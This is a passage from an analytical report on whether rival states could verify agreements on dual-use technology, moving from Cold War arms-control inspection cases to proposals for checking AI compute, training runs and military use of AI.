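| 1980s | Partners against the Soviet Union | It hardly mattered | Loosened, with some arms sales |
| 1990s and 2000s | Wary | Officials believed they largely could | Looser for civilian than for military customers |
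| Since 2019 | Increasingly hostile | Officials doubted it more and more | Long blacklists, then country-wide chip rules |

Hostility and the blurring of lines between firms, state and army rise together in the top and bottom rows, so those periods can't separate their effects. The 1980s suggest that hostility comes first, because the United States was then friendly to China and armed it without worrying about which parts of its largely state-run economy were civilian and which were military.

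Evidence from the 1990s supports Kot's argument better. China's army made a show of force near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, yet the United States loosened its controls on computers in 1996. Commerce may explain this, since American allies were ready to sell China what American companies could not, and officials argued that refusing sales would only hurt American industry. But the new controls set a lower limit on sales to military customers than on sales to civilians, and neither commerce nor hostility alone gives much reason for that difference. A government would want both limits only if it thought it could tell the customers apart.

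The comparison also has a problem that better history would not solve. It requires hostility to stay fixed while distinguishability changes, but Kot treats distinguishability as a perception that hostility helps to form. Kot answers that the two reinforce each other. Fear makes officials look for military ties, and the party cells and fusion policies they find make the fear more convincing. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any sequence of events would fit it.

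Comparing companies might work better than comparing periods, since all Chinese companies face the same American hostility at any given time. The Validated End-User programme might allow such a comparison. If being able to check a customer matters, civilian companies that passed the programme's vetting should have kept their access to American technology longer after 2019 than similar companies that never applied. Even if they did, a sceptic could say that Washington had vetted only the companies it already trusted.

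## What inspection achieved for earlier dual-use technologies

When a rival cannot tell from outside what a technology is for, its owner can offer inspections. Governments have accepted them for some technologies and refused them for others. West Germany let foreign inspectors into its nuclear plants, but the United States would not risk giving Soviet inspectors access to its spacecraft. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces much of this variation to distinguishability, which is how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely a country uses a technology.

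### Seeing enough without seeing too much

An agreement to limit a weapon is worth little if a party can break it unnoticed. This detection problem is worse when the civilian and military versions look alike, because satellites and spies that could otherwise tell them apart are no longer enough. Each government needs to know what happens inside the other's buildings, so it must either spend much more on intelligence or ask for inspectors.

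Inspectors also see things they did not come to check. Suppose two countries ban armed drones but allow unarmed ones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check compliance. They might notice a weakness that the army's other drones share, learn how fast the country could build drones in wartime, or identify a workshop to sabotage. They might also see a power system design that their own country's firms would like to copy. The risk of revealing such secrets is called the disclosure problem. It grows with integration, because inspecting a widely used technology can expose more secrets. An inspector in a uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, learns a lot about enrichment but little about the country's tanks.

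Both problems limit inspection as a costly signal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that being trusted is worth 10 to either type of state. A revisionist might lose 15 by accepting inspectors, because they would probably catch it, while a status-quo state might lose 3 in trade secrets. Only the status-quo state would accept, so its rival would learn which type it was. If the technology were used throughout the army and economy, the status-quo state might lose 12 from the same inspection. Both types would then refuse, and the rival could not tell them apart. Less intrusive inspections would harm the status-quo state less, but they might catch so few cheats that a revisionist would accept them too.

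### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Five of the technologies changed so much over time that they count twice, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they rated distinguishability and integration as high or low, then looked at whether states agreed on limits and how states planned to check those limits. The table combines the theory's predictions with the outcomes listed in *Dual Use Deception*.

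| | Easy to tell civilian from military | Hard to tell civilian from military |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use (low integration)** | **Few obstacles.** 2 episodes, both with agreements: long-range rockets after 1970 and early space technology | **Detection problem.** 6 episodes, 3 with agreements: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology |
| **Wide use (high integration)** | **Disclosure problem.** 16 episodes, all with agreements, though victors imposed 3 of them on defeated countries | **Both problems, or the "dead zone".** 5 episodes, 1 with an agreement, which had no means of verification |

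The 16 episodes in the lower left are mostly conventional weapons such as warships, aircraft and artillery. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspectors, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. When governments did want inspections, they restricted what inspectors could see. After the Korean War, for instance, inspectors could count weapons only at agreed ports of entry. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, but only for a fixed period.

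These results show more clearly that distinguishability matters than that integration does. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes involving easily recognised technologies, compared with 4 of the 11 involving technologies that were hard to recognise. Among those 11, they reached agreements in 3 of the 6 cases with narrow integration and 1 of the 5 with wide integration. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the claim that integration matters depends mainly on the histories of particular negotiations.

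### How missiles became easier to limit

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and some other weapons. American satellites had already helped to find the main Soviet space facilities. But according to a US intelligence estimate of December 1962, the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same booster rockets and launch sites. A slightly modified Soviet missile had launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A booster leaving a Soviet factory might therefore be meant to carry either a satellite or a warhead.

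The American plan relied on inspection to tell space boosters from missiles. Each side could build as many boosters as it liked, but would have to declare the factories, announce every launch and let observers examine the rocket beforehand. It would also have to explain what each booster was for, so that it could not stockpile boosters and convert them into missiles later. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and the talks failed.

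The United States might not have gone through with the plan either. According to the study's online appendix, American officials worried that inspectors of re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back into the atmosphere, might learn about the warheads and the devices that helped them get past missile defences. They decided privately that opening the factories that made these vehicles was not in the American interest. This fits the theory badly, because Vaynman and Volpe rate long-range rockets as having few uses, which should have kept the disclosure problem small. Evidently, a technology with few uses can still hold secrets that its owner will not risk. The Soviet Union also had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to inspection, since it was behind in missiles and expected to catch up.

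By the early 1970s, the superpowers had moved their missiles into silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed on open pads and grew larger to lift heavier loads. In a 1971 estimate, US intelligence analysts could easily distinguish the Soviet missile force from the space programme. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides limited their long-range missiles in the SALT agreements of the 1970s, relying on their own intelligence to check compliance. Later treaties added inspections of missiles, but none required access to civilian space rockets.

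Since 1964, the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles, and satellites had improved. Both governments also wanted to reduce nuclear risks after the Cuban missile crisis. Vaynman and Volpe answer that parity and fear explain why the superpowers wanted a deal, but not why civilian rockets stopped being an obstacle to one. They also argue that civilian rockets became easier to tell apart from missiles independently of any improvement in satellites. That is reasonable, but they add in their appendix that better satellites made the new differences easier to see. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

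### The Space Shuttle and the ban that failed

The purpose of space technology became harder to identify in the same years. Early satellites could do only a few things, and their orbits and radio signals often showed what they were for. An American analyst concluded in 1969 that an interested observer could usually identify the type of a Soviet spacecraft from public information. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, did not provide for inspection. American officials expected to detect any significant violation through their own intelligence.

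During the 1970s, manned spacecraft increasingly docked with space stations. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time.

In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the Space Shuttle, which had not yet entered service, to the list of banned weapons. Some Soviet analysts feared that it could attack satellites or even drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. The Americans replied that they would never use it against satellites and refused to limit it, but they could not devise a way for the Soviet Union to verify this, so the Soviets had only their word for it. The Americans also worried that the Soviet Union could use docking flights as cover for developing a weapon.

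Inspection might have helped verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but the Reagan administration thought it too dangerous. In a 1984 report to Congress, the administration argued that nobody could verify a complete ban, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that letting Soviet inspectors examine American space systems might expose sensitive information and harm civilian uses of space. By then the armed forces used satellites for surveillance and to support precision weapons, and many civilian industries also depended on them. In the last round of talks, American officials stressed the importance of on-site inspection but would not accept the risks of hosting it.

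Worsening relations do not explain well why the anti-satellite talks failed. Some scholars blame the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which ended a period of détente in December 1979, but the talks had stalled well before then, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979. The two governments also agreed on elaborate inspections of missiles in 1987, when they could not agree on anti-satellite weapons. If hostility alone had prevented agreement, it should have blocked the missile treaties as well.

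One or both sides may not have wanted a ban, and that possibility is harder to rule out. The Soviet Union began testing anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s, and the United States tested one successfully in 1985. A government that wants to keep a weapon has a motive to say that a ban on it could not be verified, so the 1984 report is weak evidence by itself. The Carter administration's record is more persuasive because its senior officials expected verification to be extremely difficult even though it had made a verifiable ban its official policy in 1978.

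Even an honest government has to decide how much doubt it can tolerate. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the nuclear test-ban negotiations of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were meant to resolve cases where earthquake sensors could not distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement showed that seven a year would be enough and three would not. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

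### Why West Germany accepted inspectors

Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are also very hard to tell apart from a distance, yet inspectors have worked in civilian nuclear plants for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. They could still enrich uranium and produce plutonium if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that the work was peaceful. A senior American official said in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear plant, but finding out what went on inside usually required an inspection.

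If the Soviet Union misjudged West Germany's nuclear programme, it might attack to stop a German bomb before it was ready. Inspection let Moscow check that West Germany was not secretly building one, but West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe point out that these officials did not mention any danger to the country's defences outside the nuclear industry. An inspector could learn how close West Germany was to being able to build a bomb, and perhaps which plants to target in a war, but little about its armed forces.

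Inspection lets a peaceful state signal its aims even when the civilian and military uses of its technology are hard to tell apart. Inspectors can measure what goes into an enrichment plant and what comes out, so a state that diverts uranium to a bomb has to hide the shortfall. If inspection made a weapons programme as hard to disguise as in the earlier case where the uses are easy to tell apart, a clean result would leave a rival 93% sure of the state's peaceful aims instead of 61%. Low integration let West Germany provide this evidence without exposing its army.

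The case does not show that Moscow became more trusting. The appendix relies mainly on American documents for West German thinking, including a State Department memorandum on why West Germans opposed the treaty. Some in Bonn may still have had fears that such a document left out. The superpowers also pressed other countries to join the treaty, and accepting inspectors under pressure is weaker evidence of a government's aims than volunteering would be. The inspectors' measurements were still evidence of what West Germany was doing, whatever its reasons for admitting them.

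Inspectors' measurements covered only the plants they visited. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in the early 1990s, the IAEA gained stronger powers in 1997 to look for hidden sites. Inspection also did little to slow a state that decided to switch from peaceful work to weapons. The State Department noted in 1968 that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would be the closest to a bomb, and the treaty let them remain that close.

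### A treaty without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing or possessing biological weapons but had no system for checking compliance, partly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspection. The United States had already decided to give up its own, which it considered of little military use, and assumed that the Soviet Union would see little benefit in cheating. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then invested heavily in a biological weapons programme.

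Vaynman and Volpe count this treaty as an agreement in their data, but it gave other states almost no evidence of Soviet intentions, since a state that planned to cheat could sign it too. They suggest that having no treaty might have been better. Across all their cases, a high rate of agreement does not show that inspections made rivals trust each other, because a government may sign a treaty with a rival it thoroughly distrusts if it expects to catch any cheating.

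The coding of biotechnology is the most doubtful. The appendix rates biotechnology after 1953 as having narrow military use but wide civilian use, and puts it in the dead zone. Chemical technology has the same ratings, but it appears in the upper right of the table with nuclear technology. States agreed to intrusive inspections of the chemical industry in 1993.

Vaynman and Volpe classified each technology by whether military or commercial worries had mattered more in the negotiations. Chemical companies disliked inspections, but governments already regulated them heavily, and their mature industry had few secrets that would help a competitor. Biotechnology companies had valuable research to protect and opposed inspections more strongly. This explanation of the two outcomes is sensible, but Vaynman and Volpe use the same negotiations both to classify the technologies and to test their theory.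 The explanation also suggests that the value of an industry's secrets may matter more than how widely people use its technology.

Classifying both technologies by a single rule would change the results. If wide civilian use were enough to put them in the dead zone, states would have reached agreements in 2 of 5 narrow cases and 2 of 6 wide ones, a small difference. If military use decided the classification, the figures would be 4 of 7 narrow cases and 0 of 4 wide ones. The contrast would be sharper, but it would be harder to explain why the 1972 treaty had no inspectors.

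The result also depends on when biotechnology became widely used. The study uses 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but its appendix says that civilian uses expanded dramatically only in 1973, when researchers gained a technique for modifying genes. Governments had already signed the convention by then. If the study had used 1973, the treaty would count as covering a narrowly used technology, for which the theory expects states to accept inspectors. In the study's defence, the drafters had already recognised that biotechnology was spreading through science and industry and that effective inspections would have to be very intrusive.

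A later attempt to add verification to the treaty also failed. Commercial secrecy was one reason, but Daley also mentions disputes over export controls and research on defences against biological attack.

### How far the study can be trusted

Vaynman and Volpe tested their own theory by coding the cases with a codebook that leaves them to judge which attribute of distinguishability matters most. They rated 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it.

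This record is less impressive than it looks, because the theory predicts only "modest" prospects for technologies with one of the two problems. The failed missile freeze and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both count as strong support, the first because detection was too hard and the second because inspectors overcame that difficulty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, also counts as strong support even though it had no inspections, on the reasoning that its drafters avoided the detection problem by banning something others could observe. The theory does make a riskier prediction about the dead zone, where a working inspection system for drones or cyber weapons would have been clear evidence against it, but the researchers found no such system.

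### From weapons to AI

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine a system's inner workings. They also expect AI to spread so widely that governments will refuse such access, for fear of revealing secrets about other weapons and products. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of which AI they have, although governments could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

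This forecast goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data. Their study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It leaves out components, methods of production and technologies that improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. In an appendix, they rate two of the excluded examples, semiconductors and high-performance computers, as widely used and as having civilian and military uses that are hard to distinguish. States have never agreed to limit either, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. Vaynman and Volpe left them out because countries gain from competing over such technologies and have little reason to limit them. If talks on AI fail, it may be just as hard to tell whether inspection was the obstacle or governments never wanted limits.

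The forecast also rests on few cases. The dead zone has five episodes, but the study records no serious attempt at an agreement on motor vehicles, and its coding of biotechnology is disputed. The other three, cyber weapons, drones and space technology, are little evidence that a problem is insurmountable.

An older case in the appendix suggests that fear of disclosure is not the only obstacle to inspection. After the First World War, the victors inspected German industry, which had about 7,000 factories, many of them able to make both civilian and military goods. Germany had lost the war and could not refuse the inspections, however much they revealed. Even so, inspectors had trouble telling general machinery from weapons machinery, and one firm produced artillery under the cover of railway work. Inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits to check that factories had not gone back to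 military production. A data centre that can switch between tasks is more like those factories than like a uranium plant.

A large AI data centre is also like a missile silo in that outsiders can find it. Daley therefore places such centres somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. To find out whom the machines serve, outsiders would have to look at the work the machines do.

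## Whether outsiders could check how AI is used

Inspectors at an AI data centre could try to find out how much computing power it has, which models the owner has trained there, and what people use those models for. How the models are used matters most to a rival state and is the hardest to establish. A state might prove that it owns 50,000 advanced chips and that it spent three months training a general-purpose model on them, but the rival still wouldn't know whether the army was using that model to plan an invasion.

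According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board describes AI verification as independent confirmation of a system's key properties, such as how it was trained, what it can do and whether its safety was properly tested. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), verification also covers how people use a system during inference, when a trained model responds to requests.

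### How many cheats a check must catch

A check on military use would not have to be very good to change a rival's decision. In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 states were peaceful, and 57 of those looked civilian. If the rival's trust threshold is two-thirds, those 57 must make up at least two-thirds of the states that pass the check. No more than 28.5 of the 40 revisionists can then pass on average, so the check has to expose about 29% of them. With a threshold of about 0.86, the limit falls to 9.5, and the check has to expose about 76%. Watching from outside exposed only 10% of revisionists when civilian and military uses were hard to tell apart.

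Both requirements are minimums because they assume that a peaceful rival will certainly hold back. If a government puts the chance of this at only 90%, because the rival may not trust it in return, the lower requirement rises from 29% to about 50%. More false alarms would also raise it. A check that wrongly flagged 20% of peaceful states instead of 5% would have to expose 40% of revisionists rather than 29%.

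### The main proposals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a framework that the IAEA uses. The RAND working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It divides the inspectors' job into four parts: confirming that declared chips did the work their owner claims, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The paper covers only work on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months.

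*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. It still concludes, like Baker and colleagues, that states could eventually verify rules on large data centres. Miles Brundage co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent.

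| Proposal | What the owner provides | What inspectors could learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location checks | Identifying numbers, owners and locations of chips | Roughly how much compute a state has, and where | Fairly simple, but chips already sold are hard to trace |
| Data-centre inspection | Access to the site and its building plans | Whether the declared chips are there, and whether hidden rooms hold more | Similar methods already work in nuclear plants |
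| Training records | Data, code and saved copies of the model | Whether the owner trained a model as it claims | Early tests exist, but owners may be able to fake records |
| Power sensors and network monitors | Electricity readings or samples of the traffic between chips | Whether known chips did a lot of undeclared work | Needs more research, then mass production |
| Secure chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Whether the work passed an agreed test | On sale for commercial use, but probably not safe from a great power |
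| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Access to staff | Anything the staff know, possibly including the purpose | Could start soon, but nobody knows how reliable it would be |

Inspectors could check a chip register by tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. A state could evade this check by using chips it bought before the register began, or by renting chips in a country outside the agreement. It could also use the best gaming chips. Harack and colleagues note that these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement may have to cover them or limit their ability to run AI.

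Once inside a data centre, inspectors could compare the building with its plans and install cameras that would show if anyone had tampered with them. Satellites could help find undeclared sites, but those underground or under water would be hard to spot. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that built a data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose staff could reveal the secret.

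Even a complete list of chips and buildings would not show who was using them. Hickey considers compute the most promising AI input to check, but notes that computing power a state sets aside for climate models could also run simulations for military planning.

### Checking what a state has trained

To check a training run, inspectors would need its data, code and settings, and copies of the model that the owner saved along the way. They could pick random stretches of the run and repeat each one on chips they trusted, starting from the saved copy. If each repeat ended very close to the next saved copy, the record would probably be genuine. An exact match may be impossible because the hardware introduces small differences.

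A dishonest owner might fake records of training that never happened, though researchers hope to catch this with further tests. It might also hand over honest records of one run and say nothing about another. Inspectors could look for the missing run by measuring how much electricity the chips used. If the declared work should have taken 8 million chip-hours but the electricity use corresponded to 10 million, the owner would have to explain the other 2 million. But if the estimate could be wrong by 10%, a secret run of half a million chip-hours could go unnoticed.

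The most accurate monitoring might require a sensor for every chip. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024 alone, so that would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. Monitors on the network between chips could also reveal undeclared work, but the most thorough ones would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

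Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also think verification will eventually be possible, but expect that states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

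These forecasts depend on governments wanting the checks to work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly assumes substantial political will. The technology also needs testing by people trying to defeat it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed such tests as future work, and Baker and colleagues called for them a year later. Until those tests are done, nobody can say with much confidence what share of cheats a system would catch.

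### Proving a claim without revealing the model

Inspectors who examine training records could see a company's or an army's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose avoiding this with a "cryptographic commitment", a short code calculated from a much larger set of data. The code does not reveal the data, but if the owner later presents different data, its code will not match the original.

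An owner could produce these codes while its chips were working, and later take the full data to a secure data centre that both governments controlled, perhaps in a neutral country. A computer there would check that the data matched the codes and run a test whose contents the inspectors could keep secret, and only the result would leave the building. To stop anyone stealing the data, either government might keep the right to wipe the machines. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but say the building would face security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

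Another method, "confidential computing", builds the protection into the chips. Each party encrypts its data so that only a program they have all approved can read it, and the chip signs the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined in which each participant could keep its data private. Harack thinks companies could use the approach at scale today for commercial models, but would not rely on current versions to keep out the United States or China.

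The record of secure hardware supports that caution. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Software updates usually can't fix a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States might also each doubt security features designed by the other's companies.

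### What employees might reveal

Asking employees needs much less new technology, and an employee may know why the army wanted a model, which a power meter can't measure. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model listed 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254, any of whom might notice something wrong. Brundage suggests an international system of rewards for people who expose false claims about AI, like the bounties that American financial regulators pay for reports of fraud.

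A government could hide military AI work by restricting it to a few people it trusted and watched closely. Even if 287 people helped build a model, possibly none of them would know how an army later used it. AI may also take over more of the programming, which would leave fewer people who could reveal a military use.

### The weakest part of the system

A state that wants to cheat will look for the method that inspectors are least likely to notice. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that a system's overall detection rate is about that of its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of states that faked training records and 80% of those doing secret work in known data centres, but only 20% of those with hidden data centres. Careful cheats would build hidden data centres, so inspectors would catch about 20% of them, which is too few to meet even the lower trust threshold.

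Outsiders could combine several methods of finding hidden data centres. A method that caught 30% of them would only just meet the requirement for the lower threshold. Five such methods would together catch 83%, enough for the higher threshold, if they were fully independent, but in practice they would not be. For instance, a state that was good at keeping its staff quiet could defeat both interviews and whistleblower schemes.

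### Why purpose is harder to check

Nearly all these proposals check how much compute a state has or what its computers did. They could catch a state that broke a limit on training, but a revisionist state may not need to break one. Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size, and inspectors can detect every violation. One country trains a permitted model, which it would use in its hospitals if it is peaceful or in its army if it is revisionist. It passes the inspection either way, so a rival that was 60% sure of its peaceful aims beforehand is still 60% sure afterwards.

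Harack and colleagues explain why regulating how people use models is harder than regulating how developers train them. People use models in many places and for many purposes, and inspectors would have to see more private information. Even a small amount of use could be dangerous, and most existing methods of proving which model produced an answer are far slower than producing the answer. The same request can also be innocent or hostile depending on who makes it. A security expert might ask a model to find flaws in a program in order to repair them, while a criminal might ask the same thing in order to break in.

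Inspectors could read a random sample of requests, chosen after the owner had committed to a record of them all. If 1,000 of 10 million requests came from the army, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. But the inspectors would also have to recognise it, and an army's request for help with fuel supplies may look much like a haulage company's. If they could recognise only one military request in ten, their chance of finding one would fall to about 10%. Reading more requests would raise that chance, but it would also turn up more civilian requests that looked suspicious.

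An agreement could instead ban military models. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the use of weapons data in training large models. They acknowledge that small models, which their proposals are not designed to catch, may be enough for narrow military tasks. An army could also fine-tune a permitted general model for military use.

Harack is more hopeful, and argues that a state could use verification to show that its civilian computers were doing civilian work. This might be possible if the two governments could define "civilian" by a rule that a computer could check, such as allowing only approved customers to use a particular data centre. An approved customer could still pass its results to the army, but the rule would at least stop the army from openly renting the machines.

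Chip counts would make such a rule more useful. If a state had a million advanced chips and could show that 900,000 served only approved civilian customers, its army could have no more than about 100,000, apart from any chips inspectors had missed. Without the total, the same proof would not limit how many chips the army could have elsewhere. Brundage similarly argues that even if some of a government's projects are shown to be harmless, it will remain under suspicion unless others can rule out large secret ones.

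Baker and colleagues hope that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace American bans on selling chips to whole countries. Military users are the reason for the bans, so the checks would have to identify them. Proof that a Chinese company had kept its chips at the declared address would not be enough.

### Limits that apply to everyone

If inspectors cannot tell civilian from military AI, governments could limit both. A cap on the size of training runs would restrict an army's largest models whatever their stated purpose, and inspectors would only have to measure the runs. But the cap would also deny hospitals and factories the benefits of larger models.

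That loss could make an agreement harder to keep. In the earlier assurance game, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each state, competing alone was worth 3, and mutual competition was worth 2. Suppose a cap reduces the civilian benefits of each state that obeys it by half a point. Mutual restraint is then worth 3.5, and a state that obeys the cap alone gets −0.5 instead of 0. The trust threshold rises from two-thirds to about 0.83, and the share of cheats that inspectors must catch rises from 29% to about 72%. If the cap lowered benefits by more than a full point, competing alone would be worth more than mutual restraint, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

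A cap on training may be easier to check than a ban on military use, but inspectors may also have to catch more cheats. Whether a cap is worthwhile depends mainly on how much civilian benefit would have come from the larger models it would prevent, and governments would have to estimate that before anyone had built them.

Daley considers a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let others monitor them, but could train whatever they liked. This would burden civilian users much less. Each government would know when the other was about to train a powerful model, but not what the model was for.

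Any limit based on compute will also become outdated. Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute, and some models perform better when they use more compute to answer a question, without further training. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that states could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely, but suggest that verification could give states time to prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread.

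### Would governments accept the inspectors?

The main reason for optimism about AI inspection is that training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips, too many to hide easily. But Vaynman and Volpe predict that governments would refuse to admit inspectors who might learn too much.

Even simple records could reveal a lot. Daley warns that monitoring how a country's chips are used could show how quickly it can mobilise them in a crisis, where its computing network is weakest and which sites do national-security work. A rival could combine these records with satellite images and data on company hiring, or store them until better AI could extract more from them. A government worried about this would provide less information. Its rivals would then be less certain that it was complying, and might demand more access.

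Privacy-preserving technology is the best answer to this objection, but not yet a complete one. Daley cites research that measured and reduced the information leaking from six narrow verification tasks. That is encouraging, but protecting a whole country's records from a hostile intelligence service would be much harder. No agreement can control what that service learns from other sources, either.

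Outsiders could probably estimate how much compute a state has and check its largest training runs, as the optimists argue. The objection that inspections would expose secrets is much stronger for military use. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain "limited" even after five years of serious effort. They advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that future inspectors would see less of it. That would help with new data centres, but an army that rents commercial models has already mixed its work with that of other customers.

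### What American evaluators could tell a foreign government

American AI companies agreed to more outside scrutiny in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it. Later that month, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

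Evaluators embedded in an AI company could learn much more than ordinary testers. Harack wrote in April 2026 that developers generally let evaluators query a model but not examine its training data, algorithms or weights. An embedded evaluator might see all of these and also hear about unreleased models.

Outside audits of American AI companies would do little to help the Chinese government judge American intentions. An auditor who reports only to a company's board or to the US government gives China no evidence. Even a public report that a laboratory had good safety controls would be weak evidence about military use, because a government that wanted to overturn the international order would want those controls too. An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI could not normally see how the Pentagon used a model on its own network.

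A foreign government can test a model for safety without learning who uses it. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Chinese officials could read AISI's published results, but the tests did not cover who was using the model. Even if they had, the officials might not have believed a close American ally.

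The new evaluators could still learn how to examine a laboratory without leaking its secrets, and they might expose a company that broke its public promises. Brundage has suggested that neutral auditors could confirm particular claims without releasing all the evidence behind them. He also points to an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions, and thinks that militaries might eventually test each other's AI systems. For audits to reassure Beijing, American companies would have to accept auditors it trusted and let them report on military customers, which the Pentagon would probably oppose.

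## Signals that do not require telling civilian from military AI

Inspectors may never be able to reliably tell whether a shared data centre is working for a hospital or an army, so a state might look for ways to reassure its rival that don't depend on telling the two apart. It could promise never to use AI against certain targets, put something valuable at risk, or stop work that its own companies would profit from. As with the scrapped bombers, the act is convincing only if a peaceful state can accept the loss and a revisionist state would lose too much by copying it.

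### Limits on conduct

Some military agreements restrict what armed forces do without limiting what they own. American and Chinese ships and aircraft, for example, have rules to follow when they meet. At a meeting in Shanghai in November 2026, the two militaries reviewed how they had carried out those rules, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). A pilot who flies dangerously close to a foreign aircraft breaks these rules whether or not software chose the course, and the other crew can record it. A similar rule for AI might forbid attacks on the computers that run power grids. The victim would not need to know whether the attacker's model also had civilian uses.

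Vaynman and Volpe noted that a breach of such a rule is discovered only after it has done damage. The first evidence of a banned attack on a power grid may be a blackout, and the victim would then have to work out who was responsible.

Good behaviour can still be informative before any disaster if revisionists have a reason to break the rule early. Suppose they had to break into a rival's grid well in advance to prepare an attack, and that each year the rival would catch 30% of them and wrongly accuse 5% of peaceful states. After a year without an accusation, the rival's belief that a state was peaceful would rise from 0.60 to 0.67, just enough for restraint in the original assurance game. If revisionists needed no preparation, they could keep the rule until the day they attacked, and the rival would learn nothing from such a year.

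Rules of conduct work better for things an aggressive state wants to do often, such as harassing ships or stealing secrets, than for an attack it would make only once. Peaceful states could usually follow such rules without giving up much. Some might still refuse a ban on hacking into foreign power grids, because they want that access to deter attacks on their own grids.

### Four kinds of cost

In *Decoding Intentions*, CSET applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. Patell and Guest trace this classification to a 2021 article by Kai Quek. The kinds differ in whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether its later actions affect the size of that cost. The examples in the table are CSET's, but the answers in the last two columns, which apply the separating condition, are not.

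| Signal and AI example | When the sender pays | Could a peaceful state afford it? | Would a revisionist copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands:** a public commitment to test AI models | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Yes, because it expects to keep its word | Yes, unless somebody would notice and punish a breach |
| **Sunk costs:** building large test facilities | Now, whatever it does afterwards | Yes, because it wants reliable AI anyway | Yes, for the same reason |
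| **Instalment costs:** keeping accounts of how data centres use their chips | Over the following years, whatever it does | Yes, if the accounts don't expose secrets | Yes, if it can falsify them or wait |
| **Reducible costs:** investing in AI models that are easier to interpret | Now, but its later actions can win some of the cost back | Yes | Yes, because it would benefit too |

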